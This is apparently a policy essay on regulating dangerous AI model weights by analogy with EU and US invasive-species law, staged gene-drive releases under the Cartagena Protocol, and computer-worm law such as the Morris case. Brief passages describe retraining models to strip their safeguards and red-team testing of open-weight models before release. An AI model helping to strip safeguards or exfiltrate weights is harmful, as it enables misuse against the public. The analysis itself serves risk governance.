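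Article 10 of the regulation provides a faster route for urgent cases. A member state with only preliminary evidence can immediately impose any of the usual bans on an unlisted species, and then has up to 24 months to complete a full risk assessment. This looks like the best part of the regulation to copy for model weights, because it lets a government act before the assessment is finished. But by 2021, no member state had used it. The European Commission does not explain why, though governments may be reluctant to ban something on thin evidence while their neighbours still allow it.

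Once a species is on the European Union's list, the law's other articles apply automatically. One listed species, the marbled crayfish, is an aquarium animal that clones itself, so a single escaped female can found a population. Article 7 forbids anyone to intentionally import, keep, breed, transport, sell, exchange or release it. The ban on keeping applies even in a sealed tank. Article 3 defines a species to include its eggs and other reproductive parts, as well as hybrids and new breeds that could survive and reproduce.

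Article 8 allows exceptions, mainly for research and conservation. A laboratory that wants to keep the crayfish must show that the animals cannot escape and that unauthorised people cannot remove them. It needs qualified staff, continuous surveillance and a contingency plan that includes eradication. The authority approves the plan before issuing the permit, which limits the number of animals to what the facility can hold. The government publishes the species, number and purpose, and inspects the laboratory. If a crayfish gets out, the laboratory must carry out its plan immediately and may lose its permit. For uses that Article 8 does not cover, such as fur farming, Article 9 requires a compelling public interest and the Commission's authorisation.

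Compliance has been uneven. The European Environment Agency's review of 2019 to 2024 found that governments had not inspected every permit holder and that some holders had a different number of specimens than their permit listed. It also found that governments most often prioritized escape from confinement, mostly by pets and ornamental species, over other types of route.

If marbled crayfish turn up in a lake where they had not been recorded before, Article 16 of the European Union regulation requires the government to notify the Commission in writing "without delay" and to inform the other member states. It does not require the aquarium owner who lost them to report anything. That may be sensible for crayfish, since a biologist or an angler is likely to notice them first. But when weights are stolen, the holder they were stolen from will often be the only one who knows, so a law that required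 only governments to report would leave out the party best placed to do so.

Article 17 gives the government three months from that notice to start eradication, using methods that can remove the whole population permanently. Article 18 lets it decline, within two months of detection, if eradication is technically impossible, would cost far more than it is worth, or would do serious harm. If it declines, it must contain the species and manage it long term under Article 19, though the Commission can overrule the decision. Governments report that about 60% of their rapid eradication attempts succeeded at least partly or temporarily. A three-month deadline is reasonable for crayfish, which spread slowly, but in the earlier example of weekly doubling, one leaked copy would have become 8,192 by week 13.

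Funding is a weak point. Article 21 requires governments only to "aim" to recover their costs under the polluter-pays principle, and many governments have blamed delays on a lack of funds. The pilot fund that Nuijten describes offers €10,000 to €50,000 per eradication project, which might pay for trapping in one lake.

The European Union's rules also cover people who owned a species before it was listed. Article 31 lets pet owners keep their animals until they die, provided that the animals cannot escape or breed. Article 32 gives shops up to two years to pass their stock to permit holders or destroy it, and one year to sell to private owners. The concession to pet owners is temporary because the animals eventually die, whereas the same concession to existing holders of model weights would last as long as anyone kept the file.

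### Gaps in US law, and a model statute to fill them

The United States has no general federal law on invasive species. Congress has usually responded to one pest at a time, and the Congressional Research Service calls the result a patchwork. Farmers have the best protection, because their losses are obvious and the Department of Agriculture has long experience with inspection and quarantine. The laws that protect natural ecosystems are much weaker. A state agency that wants to introduce a foreign fish for anglers may face few obstacles and may not have to show that the fish is safe. A 1999 executive order created a council to coordinate federal agencies, but they still had to work within their existing powers.

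The response after an escape is weaker still. A state or town that finds a new invasive species has no single federal office to call, and the Congressional Research Service describes timely federal help in the first weeks or months as "rare to nonexistent". The case for rapid response depends on acting in that period. A government that wanted to apply this approach to weights would need to put an office in charge, with staff and money, before the first theft.

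The Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation in Washington, drafted a statute that states could adopt to fill many of these gaps. Odell (2004) explains in *Invasive Species Control* that the statute would give one council authority over every kind of invasive species and every route of arrival. The council would include the heads of state agencies, along with university and public members. It could delegate work to agencies with the right expertise but would remain responsible for that work. The statute also provides for emergency powers, liability for the cost of a response, and a dedicated fund.

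The statute's most useful idea for weights is its four lists: prohibited, restricted, regulated and unregulated. The drafters began with only two categories. People would need a permit even to possess a prohibited species, but they could keep a regulated one and would need a permit to release it. Odell explains that this left a problem with harmful species that had already spread across farms and forests, because it would be unreasonable to treat every landowner who had them as an offender. The restricted list covers those species. A dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded millions of times poses much the same problem. A restricted category could make it illegal for websites to keep distributing the model, but not for people to have a copy.

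International law puts some pressure on countries to control invasive species but compels them to do little. COP17, the conference of countries that have joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, ended in Yerevan on 31 October 2026. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists invasive species among the subjects of the nearly 50 decisions adopted there. The convention's scientific advisers had recommended a draft decision on invasive species a year earlier, in the convention's *Invasive alien species* (2025). The conference also found the world off track to meet 23 global targets for 2030, one of which is to cut the rate at which invasive species arrive and establish themselves by at least half. The convention's executive secretary said that the real test was what governments would change when they got home.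 Such decisions can set common goals, but countries need national laws to impose bans, require permits and provide for inspections.

### Stone and Stone's plan for abandoned robots

In an article completed in September 2025, Stone and Stone, a law professor and a practising lawyer, argue that lawmakers should prepare for "Abandoned AI" before it becomes common. They use the term for robots that go on working after their last owner has died, gone bankrupt or lost control of them. A driverless taxi, for instance, might keep collecting fares and paying for its own electricity with nobody responsible for it. As with the pythons, a victim might find no one to sue, or only someone who could not pay.

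They start with Florida's failure to guard against escaped pythons. Florida bans people from keeping the most dangerous class of wild animals, such as tigers, as pets, and charges $140 a year for a permit to keep those in the next class. But it did not require python owners to tag or sterilise their snakes, and nobody set aside money to catch any that escaped. The state now pays selected hunters an hourly wage, plus $50 for a python over four feet long, more for each extra foot, and $200 for a nest.

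Stone and Stone would license the inventor, manufacturer and owner of a risky robot, and have officials test and approve each design. Every machine would carry a tag identifying its owner, like a car's number plate. Releasing a dangerous robot without control over it could be a crime. Some machines would need a kill switch, which Stone and Stone compare to sterilising an animal, or parts that wear out after a set time. The owner would also pay a licence fee based on how hard the machine would be to catch. The fee would fund a bounty for whoever captured the robot if it was abandoned, and the owner would get some or all of it back for disposing of the robot properly.

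Officials would also need a way to tell when a robot had been abandoned. Stone and Stone suggest that the regulator test this by asking the owner to give the robot an instruction. If the robot does not obey within a set time, the owner has not shown control. The regulator would test riskier robots more often, perhaps continuously.

They mention only in passing that some AI systems may be open source, so anyone can copy them. Copying is the central difficulty for model weights, and it affects their proposals in very different ways.

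| Proposal | Does it work for a file? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| License developers and approve each model | Largely | Few organisations can train the most capable models, though many can alter published ones |
| License production | Only at large hosting sites | Anyone with a disk can make a copy |
| License possession | Before publication | Afterwards there may be millions of holders |
| Tag each unit | Partly | A tag can point to the source of a leak but not to the latest holder |
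| Make release a crime | Yes | Publishing or stealing weights is something an identifiable person does |
| Kill switch or limited life | Rarely | Files do not wear out, and whoever holds one can alter it |
| Bounty for capture | No | The finder can hand in one copy and keep another |
| Proof of control | No | Having the file does not show that nobody else has it |

Tagging works differently for a file because a copy carries the same tag as its original. A developer could make tiny changes to the weights in each authorised copy, so that a leaked file would show which laboratory or contractor had received the original. This might deter careless or dishonest insiders. It would not help officials find the people who later obtained copies, and further training or rounding of the weights might erase the mark.

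A bounty for captured copies could make things worse, because people could make more copies to hand in for the money. A reward for information is more promising. Stone and Stone note that the Lacey Act already allows payments to people whose information leads to a prosecution. A similar reward might persuade an employee to report that a colleague had taken a model home, while there was still only one stolen copy to recover.

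The control test also needs a replacement. A robot that obeys its owner is under the owner's control, at least for the moment, but a developer can still run its model normally after a thief has copied it. An inspector would instead have to check who had access to the weights, how much data left the building, and whether every authorised copy was still in its recorded location.

Laws that make release a crime carry over best to model weights, because they apply to an act that comes before the copies multiply. They can also treat leaks and deliberate releases differently. Publishing a prohibited model without approval would be an offence. For a leak, the law could punish the thief, and perhaps a grossly careless holder, but it would be harsh to treat a company with good security as a criminal because a foreign intelligence service stole its weights.

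### What a weights holder would have to do

Suppose a government adopted rules of this kind for models that could give a novice substantial help in making a pandemic virus. The regulator would first have to decide what to list. The EU's three-year process suggests that a list of named models would always be out of date, especially if open models trail closed ones by only a few months. It would make more sense to list a class of models, defined by what they can do in tests, and require developers to test any model above a certain size before publishing it. A model that reached the threshold in those tests would count as listed from that day, without a separate decision.

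The listing would also have to cover altered copies, as the European Union's list of invasive species covers eggs and hybrids. Otherwise someone could change a few weights and claim to have a different model. The listing would include compressed versions, partial files and models made by further training. A new model trained on the listed model's answers is harder to classify, because it may contain none of the original weights. The regulator could test it as a new model, much as biologists would assess a different species with similar habits. A derivative that had lost the dangerous ability could come off the list.

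A listed model, like a listed crayfish, would be illegal to publish, sell or pass on, and illegal to keep without a permit. To get a permit, the developer would have to provide evidence that outsiders could not remove the weights. Following Article 8, it would also have to name the sites and the staff with access, limit the number of copies, monitor them continuously and submit a plan for responding to an escape. Researchers who received a copy would need a permit too. The permit could still let the developer sell answers from the model, since customers would not receive the weights. This is looser than the EU's rule, which forbids most commercial use of listed species, but a ban on all commercial use would probably be unacceptable for the most capable models.

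Some permit conditions could slow the theft of a model. If the permit capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, a thief would need more than 14 days, instead of a few hours, to send out a model the size of Kimi K3, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing. The connection could still carry around 300,000 tokens a second to customers, because text takes up so little space. The cap would not stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so the permit would also need rules on physical access.

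The holder would also have 24 hours to report an escape. The 24 hours would have to start when the holder had good reason to suspect a leak, since proving one could take weeks. A useful first report would give the model's name and size, its dangerous abilities, how it probably got out, any identifying marks in the file and whether anyone had posted it publicly. The authority could then ask hosting sites to block the file, ask companies that rent out chips to watch for it, and warn likely targets.

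The value of a 24-hour reporting deadline depends on what the thief does with the weights. If a spy takes one copy and keeps it secret, the number of copies hardly changes in a day, and a prompt report may help investigators find it. If someone posts the weights publicly and the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy would become more than 16 million in 24 hours, unless demand ran out first. The report would then mainly serve to warn potential victims of attacks. A law could require a report within an hour of discovering a public posting and allow the full 24 hours for a suspected theft.

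A holder may also have reason to hide a leak despite a duty to report it. It is often the only one who knows, and by reporting it could lose its permit, its reputation and a great deal of money. The EU's rule that a permit holder may lose its permit after an escape could therefore encourage silence. The penalty for hiding a leak would have to be much larger than the penalty for suffering one, and a holder that had followed its permit and reported on time might reasonably keep the permit. Even then, the law would work only if the holder noticed the leak.

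## The case for staged release with consent, as for gene drives

Several research groups hope to release mosquitoes with gene drives, which would spread through the wild populations that carry malaria and shrink or alter them. Yacine Djibo, who directs the health group Speak Up Africa, points out in The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course* that malaria kills nearly one child a minute. Rules written mainly to keep new organisms out would block such a release. Liability alone would come too late, because nobody could recall the mosquitoes once they were released.

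Supporters of staged release accept that an irreversible release may be worth making. They want the releaser to first get consent from the people the organism will reach, then proceed in steps, assessing the results of each before taking the next. Some AI researchers now propose a similar sequence for model weights.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on one at random. If a mosquito has one altered copy and one ordinary copy, about half of its offspring inherit the alteration. An engineered gene drive carries instructions for a molecular cutting tool, usually the gene-editing system CRISPR. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the tool cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place. The cell repairs the break using the altered chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the ordinary one. Nearly all the offspring then inherit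 the drive, and the process repeats when they produce eggs and sperm.

Let *e* be the share of cells in which this copying succeeds, and *q* the drive's share of all copies of the gene in the population. A mosquito with one drive copy passes it to (1 + *e*)/2 of its offspring instead of 1/2. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does its carriers no harm, its share in the next generation is

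*q*′ = *q* + *e* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If *e* is zero, the drive's share stays constant. If *e* is 90%, carriers pass the drive to 95% of their offspring, and a drive that starts at 1% reaches 12% after four generations, 37% after six, 80% after eight and 99% after ten. Malaria mosquitoes can produce ten generations in about a year.

A drive can also spread even if it harms its carriers. Suppose carriers leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring than other mosquitoes. While the drive is rare, it multiplies by about (1 + *e*)(1 − *s*) each generation, so at 90% copying it spreads as long as *s* is below 47%. An ordinary gene that did this much harm would soon die out. Natural selection therefore may not remove a drive that turns out to be a mistake. It can still stop a drive if a mutation changes the place where the tool cuts. Mosquitoes with that mutation are immune to the drive, and if the drive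 is harmful, their descendants replace the carriers.

### Drives designed to stay local

The drive in this calculation can spread through a population from a handful of founders. Biologists have designed other drives that spread only after a large release or that die out over time.

One gene drive design spreads only if altered mosquitoes exceed a threshold share of the population. Suppose that altered and wild mosquitoes produce few surviving young when they mate with each other, but breed normally among themselves. The rarer type mates mostly with the more common one, so it leaves few surviving young and declines. If the two types are otherwise equal, the threshold is half the population. A large release could establish the altered type in one valley, while a few strays in the next valley would die out. Releasing enough wild mosquitoes would also reverse the change.

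Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who worked with Gopal and colleagues on the liability proposal for weights, helped to design another kind, the daisy-chain drive. It splits the drive into a chain of elements. Element C makes element B spread, and B makes A, the useful alteration, spread, but nothing makes C spread. As carriers breed with wild mosquitoes, C becomes rarer. B then stops spreading, and later A does too. With a longer chain, the alteration spreads further before it stops.

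Local drives cost more to use because a programme has to release many more insects and may have to repeat the release in each district. That could make them too expensive for controlling malaria across a continent. But a district can reasonably decide for itself whether to use a local drive. If a drive can spread from a few insects, one district's decision to release it may effectively decide for all its neighbours.

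### From the laboratory to open release

The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, updated in 2021, recommends testing in phases and starting each new phase only if the results of the previous one justify it.

| Stage | What the team does | What it should show before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Breeds the mosquitoes in small cages behind several barriers | The drive copies itself at the predicted rate, has the intended effect and does not quickly meet resistance |
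| Large cages | Keeps mixed populations for many generations in more natural conditions | The spread matches the models, and the mosquitoes have not become better carriers of other diseases |
| Isolated site | Makes a small release on an island or in a remote settlement, with local agreement | The drive behaves in the wild as it did in the cages, and monitors can follow where it goes |
| Open release | Extends the release area by area | Malaria falls without serious ecological harm, and monitoring continues for years |

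In 2018 a team led by Andrea Crisanti at Imperial College London reported that a drive aimed at a gene needed for normal female development had wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations. But a cage holds hundreds of mosquitoes, while a wild population may hold many millions and is far more likely to include a mutation that resists the drive. Cages also leave out predators, seasons and migration. These differences are the reason for a trial at an isolated site.

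The trial at an isolated site is also the weakest step. Esvelt and other researchers concluded from computer models in 2018 that the drives then available would probably invade neighbouring populations even if only a few carriers reached them. A boat, a storm or a person who wanted the drive elsewhere could carry those few off an island. An island trial of such a drive may therefore amount to a slow open release. Testing a local drive first reduces the danger but gives less information about how the spreading version would behave.

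By the end of 2025 no team had released an engineered gene drive into the wild. The research project Target Malaria had released only modified mosquitoes without a drive, in Burkina Faso, partly to gain experience and local trust. It released sterile males in 2019 and another strain in August 2025. Later that August the government ordered the project to stop and destroy its samples, although the project had permits and the agreement of the villages concerned. Because the mosquitoes carried no drive, the alteration would die out by itself, but if they had carried one that spreads, the order would have come too late to stop it.

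### Advance informed agreement

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living modified organisms, meaning those altered with modern biotechnology. Under its main rule, advance informed agreement, the exporter or its government has to notify the importing country before the first shipment of an organism intended for release, and describe the organism and its risks. The importing government should acknowledge the notice within 90 days and normally has 270 days to decide. It may approve, refuse, set conditions, or ask for more information or time. If it doesn't reply, that does not count as approval, and it may refuse even when the science is uncertain.

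This procedure applies only when an organism is shipped from one country to another. Third World Network, a campaign group critical of gene drives, argues that a self-spreading organism is almost bound to cross borders and so strains the system of consent. A government could approve a drive developed and released entirely within its territory, and the procedure would not require its neighbours' consent because they would not be importers. The protocol has a different rule for organisms that cross borders by accident. A government that learns of a release likely to spread abroad and do significant harm must notify and consult the countries that may be harmed, but those countries have no power to refuse.

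Publishing weights creates the same problem. A French developer that posts a model online does not send it to Kenya in particular, and no Kenyan official receives a request before someone there downloads the file and, in effect, imports it.

### The dispute over a moratorium

Opponents of gene drives have tried to persuade members of the Convention on Biological Diversity to suspend all releases. They argue that no country can consent on behalf of its neighbours and that no later decision can undo a mistake. Some governments supported them at the 2016 conference in Cancún, but the final agreement only urged caution in field tests, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. Crisanti told the magazine that a moratorium would have been a disaster for the technology. He and others feared it would scare away funders and prevent field tests. The convention's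 *Synthetic biology* decision from that conference noted that an earlier call for precaution could also apply to "some" organisms containing gene drives.

In 2018, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity went further. They agreed that research and analysis were needed before anyone considered releasing gene-drive organisms. They also called on governments to consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. The third condition was that releasers had "sought or obtained" the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, where appropriate and in line with national law.

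Both camps could find support in this wording. GMWatch, a campaign site, presented consent as a requirement, while Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) reported that governments had rejected a text resembling a moratorium. The second reading seems closer to the legal effect, because a releaser who asks a village for consent and is refused has still sought it, and each government decides when asking is appropriate.

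Supporters of a moratorium on gene drives and the researchers who oppose it can both accept laboratory and cage work, so their practical disagreement is about the first small outdoor release. Supporters say that even this release may be irreversible. Researchers reply that cage experiments can't provide the evidence critics want. Both claims are probably true of drives that can spread from a few founders, which is a good reason to start with drives that stay local.

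### The 2024 guidance and the Yerevan decisions

The 2018 decision did not say what a good risk assessment would contain. An expert group spent several years on that question and produced an 88-page document. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), decision CP-11/7, the members of the Cartagena Protocol welcomed this "additional voluntary guidance" and invited governments, indigenous peoples and others to use it and report how well it worked. They also set up another expert group to examine which further topics might need guidance. The decision does not oblige governments to follow the guidance. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) nevertheless called the 2024 meeting a turning point because it moved the discussion towards how to do the research safely.

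Outside the treaties, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, met in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. It voted to adopt a policy on synthetic biology, the wider field that includes gene drives, and rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The vote does not bind any government, but it removed a likely source of pressure for a ban.

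By 2026 the argument had shifted to what governments should pay for. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) argued that countries needed the means to develop and benefit from these technologies more than they needed further assessments. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) called for the money and training to go first to regulation, with attention to liability for damage. The drafts for the October conference in Yerevan left much of this unsettled. One draft, by the Convention on Biological Diversity's scientific advisers, put square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, around both a new expert group on risk assessment and an expansion of training. Their draft decision in the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026) bracketed even the choice between "adopts" and "takes note". Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, wrote that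 the summer's talks had only "inched forward".

The Yerevan meetings adopted decisions on both subjects, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, which does not describe their terms. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long summary of the main outcomes published on 31 October, is largely about money in its account of the talks and has no section on either subject. A moratorium on gene drives would have been major news, so the decisions probably did not include one. If so, the 2018 conditions remain the main global statement on releases, fourteen years after the convention's members first urged precaution with synthetic biology.

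### The Supplementary Protocol on damage

Consent to a release does not settle who must act if the release goes wrong. That question was among the most disputed in the negotiations for the Cartagena Protocol. According to Yifru, Garforth and Scarone's *Review of Issues, Instruments and Practices Relevant to Liability and Redress* (2012), some governments wanted liability rules, others wanted none, and the negotiators ran out of time. They left an article promising a process to address liability, which members would try to finish within four years of its start in 2004. That process led to the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which was adopted in 2010 and came into force in 2018.

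The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol relies on officials more than courts. When a modified organism that originated in a cross-border movement causes damage, the government must require the "operator" to respond. The Convention on Biological Diversity's summary defines an operator as anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism. The treaty text lists examples, including the permit holder, developer, producer, exporter, importer and carrier, but lets each country decide who counts. This definition is much looser than the channelling rule for reactors.

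Damage means a significant adverse effect on biological diversity that people can measure or otherwise observe, taking account of risks to human health. A change counts as more significant if it will not be reversed naturally within a reasonable time. This test is hard to apply to a gene drive that eliminates a mosquito species, because that permanent change to biodiversity may be what the drive's makers promised. Officials would have to decide whether the intended result also counts as damage.

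The operator must take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or reduce the damage, or to restore what was harmed. It must also act if damage is sufficiently likely without a timely response. If it fails to act, the authority can do the work and recover the cost from the operator. There must still be a causal link between the organism and the damage. For private losses, such as a farmer's lost income, countries may apply their ordinary civil law or write special rules.

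Most of the features that make the tanker treaties effective are optional in this treaty. Each government may exempt acts of God, war and civil unrest, and may add other exemptions, time limits and caps on cost. It may also require insurance or other financial security, but does not have to, and the treaty creates no international fund. More than fifty countries have joined, compared with more than 170 for the Cartagena Protocol itself. No widely reported case has tested the treaty, and the best-known escapes of modified crops ended in private lawsuits and settlements.

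For weights, the most useful part is probably the duty to respond before anyone has proved damage. A regulator that learned of a dangerous flaw in a published model could order the developer to warn likely targets, help hosting sites identify copies and pay for urgent defences, without waiting years for a judgment. Because a developer has no control over a published file, a law on weights would have to name the developer in its definition of operator, as the treaty's list of examples allows for organisms.

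### Tiered release of weights

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the corresponding proposal for AI in *Beyond the Binary*. They argue that because open weights have "no undo button", a model should be opened only as far as its developer has shown to be safe. They do not ask developers to withdraw existing models, many of which a credible standard might class as low-risk.

Developers could still release most models for open download immediately. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could work with it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they can run experiments without obtaining the weights. Vetted researchers might receive the weights themselves under security conditions, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records with approved scientists. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models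 may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

Government AI safety institutes would define the thresholds and the tests. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. Experts on particular dangers would help, as a scientific board does for the treaty organisation that polices chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues show the difficulty by comparing two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies and the research organisation RAND agreed that AI systems of the time could not create a biological threat unaided, but RAND, which looked at general-purpose language models, treated the danger as far more urgent.

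Each company now decides for itself which model weights are safe to release. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks do not measure that danger. Licence terms are a weak safeguard. Meta's forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

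The best argument for releasing a model in tiers is that the developer can still stop if something goes wrong. A developer that first offers a model only on its own servers can watch how millions of people use it and withdraw it if necessary, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can still publish the weights later.

A rough calculation shows how much staged release can be worth. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case publication brings $10 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of net harm. Publishing at once has an expected value of minus $11 billion. Now suppose staging delays publication enough to lose a tenth of the benefits, but catches 80% of harmful models and never blocks a harmless one. The expected value rises to plus $4.1 billion. But if the early stages catch fewer than about 60% of harmful models, the expected value is negative, and the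 developer would do better never to publish.

### Whether a file has anywhere to be tested

Researchers can test a gene-drive organism under natural conditions on an island, where the sea may keep it from spreading. Critics of tiered release object that model weights have no equivalent test site, because outsiders with enough access to do everything an attacker could do with the weights can also copy them.

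The clearest example is Meta's first Llama model, whose weights the company offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted them where anyone could download them. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file in a year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Vetted downloads can therefore work for a small group, but they are a poor way to test a model on a large and varied public.

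A sandbox avoids this because the weights stay with the developer. It is more like a cage trial than an island trial, and a developer can make it fairly realistic by letting testers retrain the model. OpenAI did something similar before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. That is much better evidence than a test of the model with its safeguards on, but it only measures what one team could do in a limited time. After publication, outsiders have years to try, with tools that do not yet exist. Well-intentioned users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it, often without standard tests detecting the change, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues.

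Developers can also stage a release by model size. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases. OpenAI could not recall a version once it was published, but each early version was less capable than the next. This is probably the nearest thing to an island trial that is possible with weights. It depends on smaller models revealing the dangers of larger ones, so it may fail if a dangerous ability appears only at the larger size. It also takes time, and competitors may release a similar model first. Two graduate students released their own reproduction of the largest version before OpenAI published it.

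Nobody has yet built a reliable equivalent of the daisy-chain drive for model weights, which would be a file that works for its first recipients but loses its capabilities as people pass it on. Özcan and colleagues describe research on models that resist harmful retraining, weights that stay encrypted without a key, and ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, all of which they consider early-stage. If one of these became reliable, tiered release would be much more attractive, because a developer could release the weights themselves with limited consequences.

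Consent is even harder to transfer to model weights. A team planning a local gene drive can identify the villages within reach and ask for their consent, but published weights reach every country with an internet connection on the same day. If the law required 190 governments to agree, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is about 15%. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore block most releases, while requiring consent only from the developer's own government would give other countries no say. Governments could instead let an international body decide by majority for the few models above the threshold. That body would have to work far faster than the biodiversity treaties, which allow 270 days for a single import decision. At the four-month gap that Mozilla estimates, a rival could publish a comparable model before that period ended.

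## The case for punishing misuse and protecting targets, as for computer worms

Security researchers keep large collections of computer worms, which is legal in most countries. Criminal law mainly applies when someone releases a worm onto other people's machines, and even then the practical remedy is usually to fix the flaw it exploited.

Some people would treat model weights the same way. They doubt that any government can police the copying of a file, so they would generally let people publish and possess weights, punish harmful use and make the likely targets harder to hurt. For example, a hospital could install security updates promptly, and a company that makes DNA to order could check what its customers order. This would keep free models available to researchers, small firms and poorer countries, but it also means accepting that some criminals will have dangerous models.

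### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a program that would copy itself across the internet. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was, according to the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). The worm could enter a machine through flaws in two common programs, through a feature that let users of one machine log in to another without a password, or by guessing passwords.

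Morris did not want the worm to slow machines down, because people would then notice it. Each copy therefore checked whether a machine already had the worm, and normally left the machine alone if it did. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a machine falsely report that it was infected, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. With the one-in-seven rule, a machine checked 700 times would collect about 100 extra copies.

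Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

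The law at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevents their normal use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The appeals court disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had specified a mental state for both the access and the damage, and Congress had removed the one for damage in 1986. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court replied that he had used the mail program and the other flawed program to break into computers, not for their intended functions, and that the worm had guessed its way into computers where he had no account.

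The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. Another federal appeals court took the same view of intent in 1996, as Kerr notes in a law review article on unauthorised access.

This rule would be useful against people who misuse AI models. Someone who told a model to break into one company's network could be guilty even if they never expected it to also shut down a hospital. But the rule does not cover a developer that merely publishes weights, because publishing a file does not involve entering anyone else's computer.

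### What the US statute covers now

Congress has since rewritten the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Morris broke. The current text, *18 U.S.C. § 1030*, has three damage offences, which differ mainly in what the offender intended.

| What the offender does | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sends a program or command that damages a computer | Intends it | 10 years, or up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
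| Intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and damages it | Reckless | 5 years |
| Intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss | None required | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year maximums apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 of loss or damage to ten computers. The third offence preserves the *Morris* rule but is only a minor crime. A prosecutor today might charge Morris with the second offence, since he knew that extra copies could crash a machine and still programmed the worm to make some.

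Stealing weights by hacking is also a crime under the Act, which forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence is five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, although federal trade-secret law allows longer ones.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue "the violator" for compensation, normally within two years, but does not let them sue anyone for the negligent design of hardware or software. A hospital could therefore use the Act to sue the author of a worm, but not the company whose faulty program the worm exploited.

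Ordinary negligence law remains available, but a crime by someone else usually ends the liability of the person who was merely careless. De Villiers (2005), in *Free Radicals in Cyberspace*, gives the example of a mechanic who fails to fasten a wheel properly, leaving a driver stranded on a busy road. If an inattentive motorist then hits the driver, the mechanic shares liability. If a passer-by deliberately shoots the driver, only the shooter is liable. Courts make an exception when the careless person encourages people whom lawsuits cannot deter, such as criminals with no money. De Villiers argues that worm writers fit this description, so a software company whose negligence left a flaw they exploit should stay liable. The same argument could apply to a developer that carelessly published a dangerous model, and it would bring back much of the liability that supporters of the worm approach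 want to avoid.

### Making or holding attack tools

The US Act has no general offence of writing or possessing an attack tool. Its closest provision bans trafficking in passwords "or similar information" with intent to defraud. Prosecutors can also charge a toolmaker with conspiracy or with helping someone else's crime.

Other countries have gone further. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw making, selling or possessing programs designed mainly for computer crime, but only when the person intends them to be used for such a crime. It exempts authorised security testing, and members can opt out of most of the rule. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for such a crime.

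These two mental requirements would have very different consequences for people who publish model weights. Under the convention's rule, the developer of a general-purpose model would be safe because the model is not designed mainly for crime, but someone who retrained it to write malicious code and advertised it to criminals would be at risk. Under the British rule, the original developer might also be at risk if it expected a few of its millions of users to commit computer crimes, though prosecutors would probably hesitate to charge the supplier of a tool with so many lawful uses.

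An intent requirement protects honest researchers, but it also makes misuse hard to prosecute. Thousands of models have been altered to disable safeguards, and many of the people who altered them could say they disliked censorship or wanted to study the results, which a prosecutor would struggle to disprove.

### WannaCry and the stolen exploit

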